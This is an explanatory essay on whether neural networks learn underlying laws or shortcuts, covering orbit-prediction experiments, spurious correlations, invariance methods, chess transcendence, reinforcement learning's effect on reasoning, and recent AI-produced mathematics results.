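Liu and colleagues searched the embeddings of the network released by Vafa and colleagues for a direction that corresponded to position. The best direction predicted position with an *R*² of about 0.86, and using it to map a circular orbit produced four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. A network that places points so inaccurately will have trouble computing a distance, let alone its inverse square. Liu and colleagues admit that the network might store positions in some nonlinear way that their method would miss.

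They then trained small networks on simple waves to see what a good map requires. The share of the variation that the map missed, 1 − *R*², was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the improvement from more data slowed markedly, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

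The other solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it on squared error. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. After a few dozen steps, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Tokens limit such errors because every prediction must fall in one of the bins. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training solved the problem, since the network then learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens for every amount of training data tested.

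Even then the network did not represent the forces precisely. The lengths of the ellipse's two axes and its orientation could be recovered from the network's activations with an *R*² of about 0.998. Like Kepler, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the positions it was given, the 100 in its context, and then continued along it.

### Two positions and a force

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current state, and two recent positions are enough to work out its velocity. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star whose gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance. With a time step of 0.2, its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it repeated its last movement, it would arrive at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by the acceleration times the square of the time step, or 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199),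 correct to three decimal places.

Liu and colleagues shortened the network's context to two positions so that it couldn't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit. Computing the pull of gravity is then a natural way to predict the next position. They used linear probes to look for both the ellipse's parameters and the gravitational force in the activations.

| Positions in the context | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
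|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An *R*² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, a hundred times as much as the 0.1% left by an *R*² of 0.999. At intermediate lengths, the networks moved gradually from one description to the other.

This evidence comes only from decoding. Liu and colleagues did not change the force represented inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They also did not repeat the test in which Vafa and colleagues trained copies of their network on new tasks, so we don't know whether the network with the short context would do better on that test.

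### General assumptions or hints about physics

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal assumptions that don't build in the law of gravity. This is fair for the first two. The first assumes that nearby numbers stand for nearby places, which is true of almost any measurement, but cutting space into tokens had hidden it from the network. The second, training on noisy contexts, is a general remedy for errors that build up and has nothing to do with gravity.

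Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which the force determines how velocity changes. A researcher who didn't know this could try many lengths, but choosing the one with the lowest prediction error would lead to Kepler's network. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate orbits, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

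Two positions were also enough only because every simulated star had the same mass. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions then give the velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so the network would need at least a third to measure how the path bends. Preferring laws that depend only on the recent past is a general assumption that has worked well in physics, but setting the length to exactly two gave the network a hint about this particular law and dataset.

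Kepler's network is still a strong counterexample to the view that training finds only averages, since nobody gave it the ellipses. Whether it misses anything important depends on what happens to the planet. If a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, two positions after the collision would be enough for a network that computes forces. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions had left its context. (No one has reported this experiment, so it remains a prediction.)

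### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Orbits before the collision contain no exceptions that could reveal the difference. Training data often do contain exceptions to a convenient rule, but *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) explains why these may not force a network to find a better one.

Suppose a network must learn to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs. In 900 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 100, the backgrounds are swapped. A rule that calls green pictures cows and beige pictures camels gets 90% right. The network can learn this rule, memorise the 100 exceptions and reach 100%. On new photographs with the same mix, it would still get about 90% right, but it would be wrong about nearly every cow on sand. Lopez-Paz says that systems that minimise training error typically do this, quickly learning a simple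 pattern that fits the majority and memorising the minority that contradicts it.

Bayat and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem. One input stood for the animal and always matched the right answer. Another stood for the background, which matched the answer in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. They made the background signal five times as strong so that gradient descent would learn it faster. They then trained with and without random numbers unique to each example, like the pattern of pebbles in one photograph.

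Without the random numbers, the network learned the background first and then switched to the animal. Once it classified the majority correctly, most of the remaining loss came from the exceptions, and the only way to reduce that loss was to give the animal more weight. With the random numbers, the network could recognise each exception by its unique numbers. This also brought the loss close to zero, which left little gradient to push the weights towards the animal. Bayat and colleagues proved that a linear model has the same two outcomes when the training set is very large and the penalty on large weights is very small.

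So the shortcut did lasting harm only when combined with the ability to memorise, and real photographs always contain enough unique detail for that. For instance, networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays have relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

Researchers measure the damage by dividing the test data into groups, such as water birds photographed over water and water birds photographed over land, and reporting accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table compares ordinary training with a method by Bayat and colleagues, which trains two networks on different halves of the data. Each network predicts the half it has not seen, where it can't have memorised the exceptions. Training for the final network puts more emphasis on the examples that these two networks predicted wrongly.

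| Data | Ordinary training, overall | Ordinary training, worst group | Bayat and colleagues' method, overall | Bayat and colleagues' method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| Faces | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| Pairs of sentences | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Online comments | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

For faces, ordinary training got 95.6% right overall but less than half right in the worst group, which shows that a high average can hide a shortcut. The other method also used gradient descent on log loss, but with adjusted scores, so the procedure does not inevitably produce the shortcut. However, overall accuracy fell on three of the four datasets. Relying on the background usually improves predictions for data like the training data, so accuracy on such data can fall when a model stops relying on it.

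(In these runs, the researchers used group labels on a separate set of examples to decide when to stop training. Without such labels, the gains were similar for birds and faces but almost disappeared for online comments.)

### Causes, effects and changing environments

An example from Lopez-Paz makes that price easy to calculate. Suppose rainfall raises the level of a river, and a gauge measures the level with some error. The rain is a cause of the level and the gauge reading is an effect of it. All three are measured as differences from their usual values, and rivers differ in a number *e*:

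rainfall = random value with standard deviation *e*

level = rainfall + other influences with standard deviation *e*

reading = level + error with standard deviation 1

The task is to predict the level from two estimates of it, the rainfall and the reading. The rainfall differs from the level because of other influences, which have variance *e*², and the reading differs from it by an error with variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, so the weights are 1/(*e*² + 1) for the rainfall and *e*²/(*e*² + 1) for the reading.

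For a river with *e* = 1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. For a river with *e* = 3, they are 0.1 and 0.9, because the river varies so much that a gauge error of 1 hardly matters. A predictor that uses only the rainfall has a best weight of 1 on every river, since a unit of rain always raises the level by one unit. Lopez-Paz calls this predictor invariant. It also matches how the level comes about. Ordinary training would not select it, because including the gauge always lowers the training error.

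A predictor that puts weight 1 − *b* on the rainfall and *b* on the reading has an expected squared error of (1 − *b*)²*e*² + *b*². We can use this formula to compare the three predictors on familiar rivers and on a much calmer one.

| Weights on rainfall and reading | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

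On the calm river, the rainfall-only predictor is 81 times as accurate as the one fitted at *e* = 3, which mostly reproduces the gauge's errors. But on the other two rivers, the rainfall-only predictor is the least accurate of the three, worse even than a predictor fitted to a different river. Although the causal rule is the same on every river, whether to prefer it depends on which rivers one expects to encounter.

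Invariant risk minimisation, which Lopez-Paz published with Martin Arjovsky and others in 2019, tries to find such rules automatically. It needs training data from several environments, such as different rivers, hospitals or countries. It looks for a representation of the input (a choice of what to keep and how to combine it) for which the same final predictor is best in every environment, and among these it looks for one with low total error. With the rivers at *e* = 1 and *e* = 3, keeping both inputs fails because the best weights differ. Keeping only the gauge also fails, since its best weight is 0.67 on one river and 0.95 on the other. Keeping only the rainfall passes because its best weight is the same on both rivers.

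To distinguish cows from camels, one could use photographs from two countries. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 70% in the other, the animal's shape is equally reliable in both, but the background is not.

Lopez-Paz acknowledges that evidence of this method beating ordinary training "was limited", citing three papers from 2021, one of which he wrote with Ishaan Gulrajani. He gives two main reasons. A label such as "cow" contains very little information, so many different representations can satisfy the condition on a few environments. The search is also hard because every change to the representation changes which final predictor is best in each environment, so researchers use approximations.

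Researchers also have to decide what counts as an environment. If all the photographs come from countries where 90% of the cows stand on grass, the background passes the test as easily as the animal does. Nobody has a general method for choosing environments, and choosing well already requires some idea of which regularities might break. Another difficulty, shown in the table, is that even a perfect solution looks worse than ordinary training when researchers test it on data similar to the training data.

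The main argument against pursuing invariance is that enough data would include both cases where each misleading regularity holds and cases where it fails. A network trained on cows in every possible place, for example, would gain little from using the background. Lopez-Paz replies that new situations keep arising, so a system in use always encounters some that its data did not cover. He also hopes that language models will make the problem easier, because a written explanation such as "I can see water in the background, so it is a waterbird" exposes the shortcut. This works only if the explanation describes how the model actually reached its answer.

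### The same image from two kinds of search

In the examples so far, testing a network on a new input can show that it relies on the wrong thing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines two networks that give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Each of the two networks produces a single picture, of a skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. The search had no fixed target, and visitors chose whatever they found interesting.

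Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rewriting the first in ordinary layers, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

Because the inputs are the pixels, one can also draw each unit's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the inner pictures are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. The networks also respond differently when a single weight is changed. One weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink, while every weight in the other network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

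Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare the first to tangled code and the second to well-organised code that does the same job. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a Picbreeder butterfly, whose gradient-trained copy again lacked internal symmetry.

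The disorder remained when the researchers used a more standard type of unit, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions instead of one at a time. They also published all the weight changes, so readers can check whether the examples were typical.

### What the comparison can't settle

The experiment changes several things at once. Picbreeder's networks result from many human choices. People like symmetrical pictures and probably kept those whose offspring were interesting, so selection favoured networks in which small changes had sensible effects. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Gradient descent fitted only the finished picture, and its objective did not reward networks in which small changes to the weights had sensible effects.

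Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all gradient descent produces this disorder. In a 2011 experiment they cite, Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm without human visitors, using a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than using gradients. Gradient descent can also learn one general method, as it did for modular addition. Training a network on many skulls might lead it to learn what they share, but Kumar and colleagues left that experiment for later.

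The wiring also differs, since the Picbreeder networks have few connections and the layered version has thousands. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the picture on the original wiring. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the pattern of connections in the layered version and trained the remaining weights from random values. The result was partly organised, with many symmetrical units. They also developed a way to remove units that duplicate others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining units more orderly.

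To measure the organisation, they changed each weight slightly and had a model that can describe pictures judge whether the result still showed a skull. In the Picbreeder network, 63% of the weights passed this test. In the best network trained by gradient descent and pruned in this way, 18% passed, and with three standard pruning methods, none did. The number of layers also had to be right. So the architecture explains part of the difference Kumar and colleagues found, but a large gap remains.

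The skull example is also very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used a separate method to count each group. They ran each question three times, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They reply that a larger model may only have covered the gaps. That is possible, but then the model's answers can no longer confirm or refute their claim.

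If two networks always give the same output, their organisation can matter only when something changes. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull comparison, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) by training networks further on part of their inputs. In the simplest case, the network computes the absolute value of a number, which is 2 for both 2 and −2. A network built by hand can compute the size of the number once and multiply it by a slope. Training it on positive numbers to use a slightly steeper slope can then steepen the negative side too, and training it back restores both. Networks trained from scratch had no such shared slope, and after repeated rounds of this training their answers for negative numbers got much worse.

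The Picbreeder networks also forgot much less than their gradient-trained copies. When Lehman and Stanley added a loss that made new networks imitate the internal organisation of the better networks, the new networks forgot less too. Gradient descent can therefore reach this organisation if the training rewards it.

The advantage held only for changes that suited the network's organisation. A change that broke the symmetry, or a jump to a very different slope, destroyed that organisation and caused forgetting. There may also be more than one good organisation. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function is identical to part of a triangle wave. A network built around the wave would adapt easily to a new frequency but perhaps not to a new slope.

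## Can a trained model go beyond what its data make likely?

Suppose that each of a thousand chess players finds the best move in a position 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are spread over many other moves. A network trained on their games with log loss learns to give the best move a probability of 0.6. It plays about as well as they do if it draws moves according to its probabilities, but if it always takes its most probable move, it plays the best move every time. A single player would find the best move in 40 such positions in a row only about once in 750 million games.

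A model that always picks its top choice, the mode of the players' choices, plays better than any of those players, but only if the right answer is already common in its data. To reach answers that its data make improbable, a model needs something else, such as a different objective.

### A network that beats its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the first idea on about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from players up to 1,300, and a third from players up to 1,500. (On such scales, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.)

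Each network then played 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the network's top choice, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500, well above that of any player in their training data. They did not do so at a temperature of 1. The third network's rating never rose clearly above those of the best players in its training data.

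A short proof shows why the low temperature matters. If all players are equally represented in every position, the network's probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected result is the average of their results and can't exceed the best player's. This limit doesn't apply when the network takes its top choice. In the first network's games, doing so raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

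The right answer only needs to be more common in the data than any other answer, even if it is in the minority. Suppose ten specialists each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise choose at random among 20 legal moves. Each is right 14.5% of the time. In any position, the best move has a probability of 0.145 in the combined data and every other move has 0.045, so a network that learns these probabilities and plays the most probable move is always right.

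The effect disappears when many people make the same error. If 30% of players find the best move and 35% fall for the same trap, a network that takes the top choice always falls for the trap, and plays that position worse than the people it learned from. Similarly, if most texts repeat the false story that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, a model that takes the top choice will repeat it every time.

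Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because better players make more similar moves. A player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 may not resemble a stronger player in this way. Moves did vary less in the higher-rated group's games, although the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often. Both successful networks stopped at about the same level, so the limit could also come from the networks' small size.

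*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds a case in which a model combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert had put together. This requires training data with varied phrasing and enough examples of such combinations. The framework does not cover the discovery of a skill that none of the experts had. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their chess result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of solutions beyond a human expert.

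### Rewarding rare answers

Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of rare answers, often with the same objective as preference training. With *p* for the old probabilities and *q* for the new ones, it tries to maximise

average reward under *q* − β × sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*)

where the second term is the penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The solution given earlier is easy to derive. Let *s* be *p* × *e*^(reward/β), divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *s* turns the expression above into

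β log *Z* − β × sum of *q* log(*q*/*s*)

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The sum in the second term is a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only if *q* equals *s*. The new probabilities are therefore proportional to the old ones times *e*^(reward/β).

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β = 0.1, the factor for the rewarded answer is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If its old probability was 0.001, its new weight is about 22, against 0.999 for all other answers combined, so its new probability is about 0.96.

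| Old probability of the only rewarded answer | New probability, β = 0.1 | New probability, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on reward can make a very unlikely answer almost certain, which training with log loss on the original data would never do. But an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

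A softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so in theory training could reach any of them. In practice, training can reinforce a good answer only if the model produces it. In 64 attempts at a problem, the model has a 6% chance of producing an answer with a probability of 0.001, and practically no chance of producing one with a probability of one in a billion. The formula describes where training would end if every answer's reward were available, not just the rewards of sampled answers.

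### New reasoning or sharper old reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, can do more than the base models they came from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared the two. The reasoning models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

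An example with two problems shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0. With one attempt at each problem, the expected share solved rises from 26% to about 50%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

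Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, mostly makes good reasoning more frequent rather than creating it. Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked answers of a stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns. This makes sense, because the teacher supplies answers that the student would never have sampled.

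But the narrowing doesn't follow from the objective. According to the formula, a correct answer with any positive probability should become more probable, so the model should have improved on the second problem in the example too. It can get worse on that problem because it rarely samples the correct answer, and because updates that help with the first problem change weights it uses for both. The study describes the six training methods it tested as far from optimal, so its results are better evidence about those methods than about what rewards could achieve.

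One reply is to train for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed however many times it tried. The team periodically replaced the old model in the penalty with the current one, which lets gains compound. By the formula with β = 0.1, an answer with a probability of one in a billion rises to 0.00002 in the first round, 0.33 in the second and nearly 1 in the third, provided the model samples it often enough to learn its reward.

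Another reply is that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the problems come in a suitable order, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues. Suppose a hard problem needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It would solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. But if easier problems use the same steps one or two at a time, training on them might raise each step's probability to 0.9. The model would then solve the hard problem in about 12% of attempts, without having been trained on a solution to it.

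Whether this counts as new reasoning depends partly on the definition, since every step was available from the start. But in practice, the model could not have reached an answer that would have taken 10²⁰ attempts before this training. The idea that training only sharpens abilities gained in pretraining fits short training runs on problems the base model sometimes solves. It fits less well when a model learns the parts of a solution separately and then combines them.

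### Move 37

Board games provide the clearest cases of programs going beyond human practice. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their match. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. DeepMind estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and another network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, looking first at moves the human-trained network rated as likely. It could still choose an unlikely move if the estimated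 outcome was good enough. Move 37 was very unlikely as a prediction of human play, but AlphaGo chose it because its search rated the positions that followed highly.

The later program AlphaZero used no human games. It started with the rules and random weights, and generated its own data by playing against itself, so each improvement in play changed the data for the next round.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero's chess contained ideas that people could learn. They searched its activations for directions associated with particular choices of plan, and kept those that its own games supported better than human games did and that a second network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then attempted positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and attempted new positions. All four did better on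 the new positions. The study had only four participants and no control group, so practice may explain some of the gain, but the results suggest that at least part of what AlphaZero found was new to experts and made sense to them.

Chess and Go are unusually favourable cases because the rules determine who wins and a program can play millions of games. Nobody can evaluate a new theory of disease or gravity as easily.

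### Hiding the discovery from the model

For science, an obvious test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. This would turn Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about a model in 1633 into an actual experiment.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tried this with a network of 110 million weights and about 30 million tokens of text. The network occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the earth moves, and further training on earth-centred astronomy made them less frequent. But explicitly earth-centred statements were rare too, at 3.3% before the further training and 1.9% after it. The model also could not keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. The paper therefore does not claim that the model reasoned its way to Galileo's view. The model's failure is also weak evidence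 about larger models.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a much larger one, with 7.24 billion weights and 54 billion tokens of historical text. They tested its command of language and used 2,344 historical events to check what it knew and whether its knowledge stopped at the 1913 cutoff. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so researchers could in principle test whether such a model can discover the theory. No one seems to have reported such a test yet. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the corpus is more than 200 times smaller than the 12.5 trillion tokens used for Motif 3.

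In a smaller experiment, *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether networks about the size of GPT-2 could discover zero in simple arithmetic without seeing examples of it. They failed, even with language pretraining. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and the networks pretrained on language needed about half as many. For models of this size, prior knowledge made zero easier to learn but did not enable them to discover it without examples.

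*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the difficulty of asking a modern model to rediscover something. A model with 20 billion weights had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, as Einstein's did with results that Lorentz had explained by an aether. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones.

| Case | Real names given | Names replaced |
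|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% |

With the names removed, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was relativity, whose formula is recognisable even when its symbols are renamed. There were only 12 trials per case, and a larger model might do better. But a reader who saw only the first column might have credited the model with scientific judgement, when it had probably recognised stories in its training data.

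### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem avoids this difficulty, because the model can't have read the solution, but someone has to check that it really is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of these papers.

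Less than a year later, Bloom selected 68 conjectures for a proper test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It can use software tools and a stored collection of mathematics papers, but not the internet. It must submit its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a persuasive but faulty argument gets no credit.

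Of five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two (3%), disproving one conjecture with a counterexample at a cost of $218 and proving another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, the same model solved five problems at least once. It solved two of these on every attempt (six of six and four of four) and two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Repeated sampling therefore helped with a few problems the model already had some chance of solving, as it does in the comparison of base and trained models, but it did not lead to solutions for the rest.

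The score somewhat underestimates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI notes that the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The result also bears on the claim that a model fitted to past text can't contradict it, because the model established the opposite of what Erdős had conjectured.

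### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

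Some of the results are on Bloom's list. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by someone by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The AI systems of that autumn could therefore exceed the 3% score.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts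 the share at about 42% of the main results by late November, perhaps because OpenAI had added more formal proofs by then. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Human proofs can contain errors too. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The new proofs are unusual because so few people understand them. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would show that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that this proof has a Lean certificate, and that the day after the release, humans had apparently understood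 almost none of the proofs.

A Lean certificate also covers only the statement in the code. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

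A more serious disagreement concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless one also proves further properties. Checking the code again won't settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

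### Known methods and unexpected results

The proofs draw on earlier work, sometimes heavily. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have solved it by the 1990s. Scientific American reports experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results OpenAI published in August used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation.

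This fits a moderate version of the critics' view, in which models combine what people have written and carry it further than anyone had the time or patience to. It does not fit the stronger version, in which models can only restate what their data already support, because the data contained Balaban's methods but not the theorem. Mathematicians also build most of their theorems from known methods, so using them does not set the model apart from mathematicians. So far the results show much less about the invention of new concepts, which the experiment with zero tested.

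Some of the announced results also contradict expert opinion. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Most experts had assumed the hypothesis was true. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the output so that experts could begin to examine it. Until they have examined it, the unit-distance result is the safer example.

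### What outsiders don't know about the training

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this ability comes from each of pretraining, reinforcement learning and long computation on each problem. Lean can check proofs automatically, so it could supply the kind of reward that the formula requires, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model this way. OpenAI has published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computation used. It has disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

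Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports one of the few remarks about training, OpenAI's statement in September that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". This could mean that the model was tested during training, or that work on open problems was part of the training. Mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

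Only OpenAI can apply the test by Yue and colleagues, which would require sampling the base model many times on the same problems to see whether any of the proofs, or their main steps, appeared before reinforcement learning. Sutherland has asked for something simpler, a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. If the model succeeded mostly on problems where existing methods nearly sufficed, that would support the view that it extends known techniques, while a more even spread of successes would count against it.

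## What would count as understanding, and do trained networks have it?

A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct whether or not the model that wrote it understood it. To decide whether the model understood the proof, we need to know what understanding is, and philosophers have defined it differently.

On the dependence account, understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on each other. Someone who understands bicycles can tell you what a larger rear sprocket would do, even if they have never ridden with one. The test is whether a learner gives correct answers about interventions and unfamiliar cases. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect this idea with Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections", and with later philosophers who tie understanding to handling new circumstances.

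On the compression account, understanding some data means having a description that generates the data and is short relative to it. For example, the six words "even numbers from 2 to 2,000" describe a list of a thousand entries.

Other philosophers think understanding requires a connection to the world, or a conscious grasp of meaning, which no behaviour can establish.

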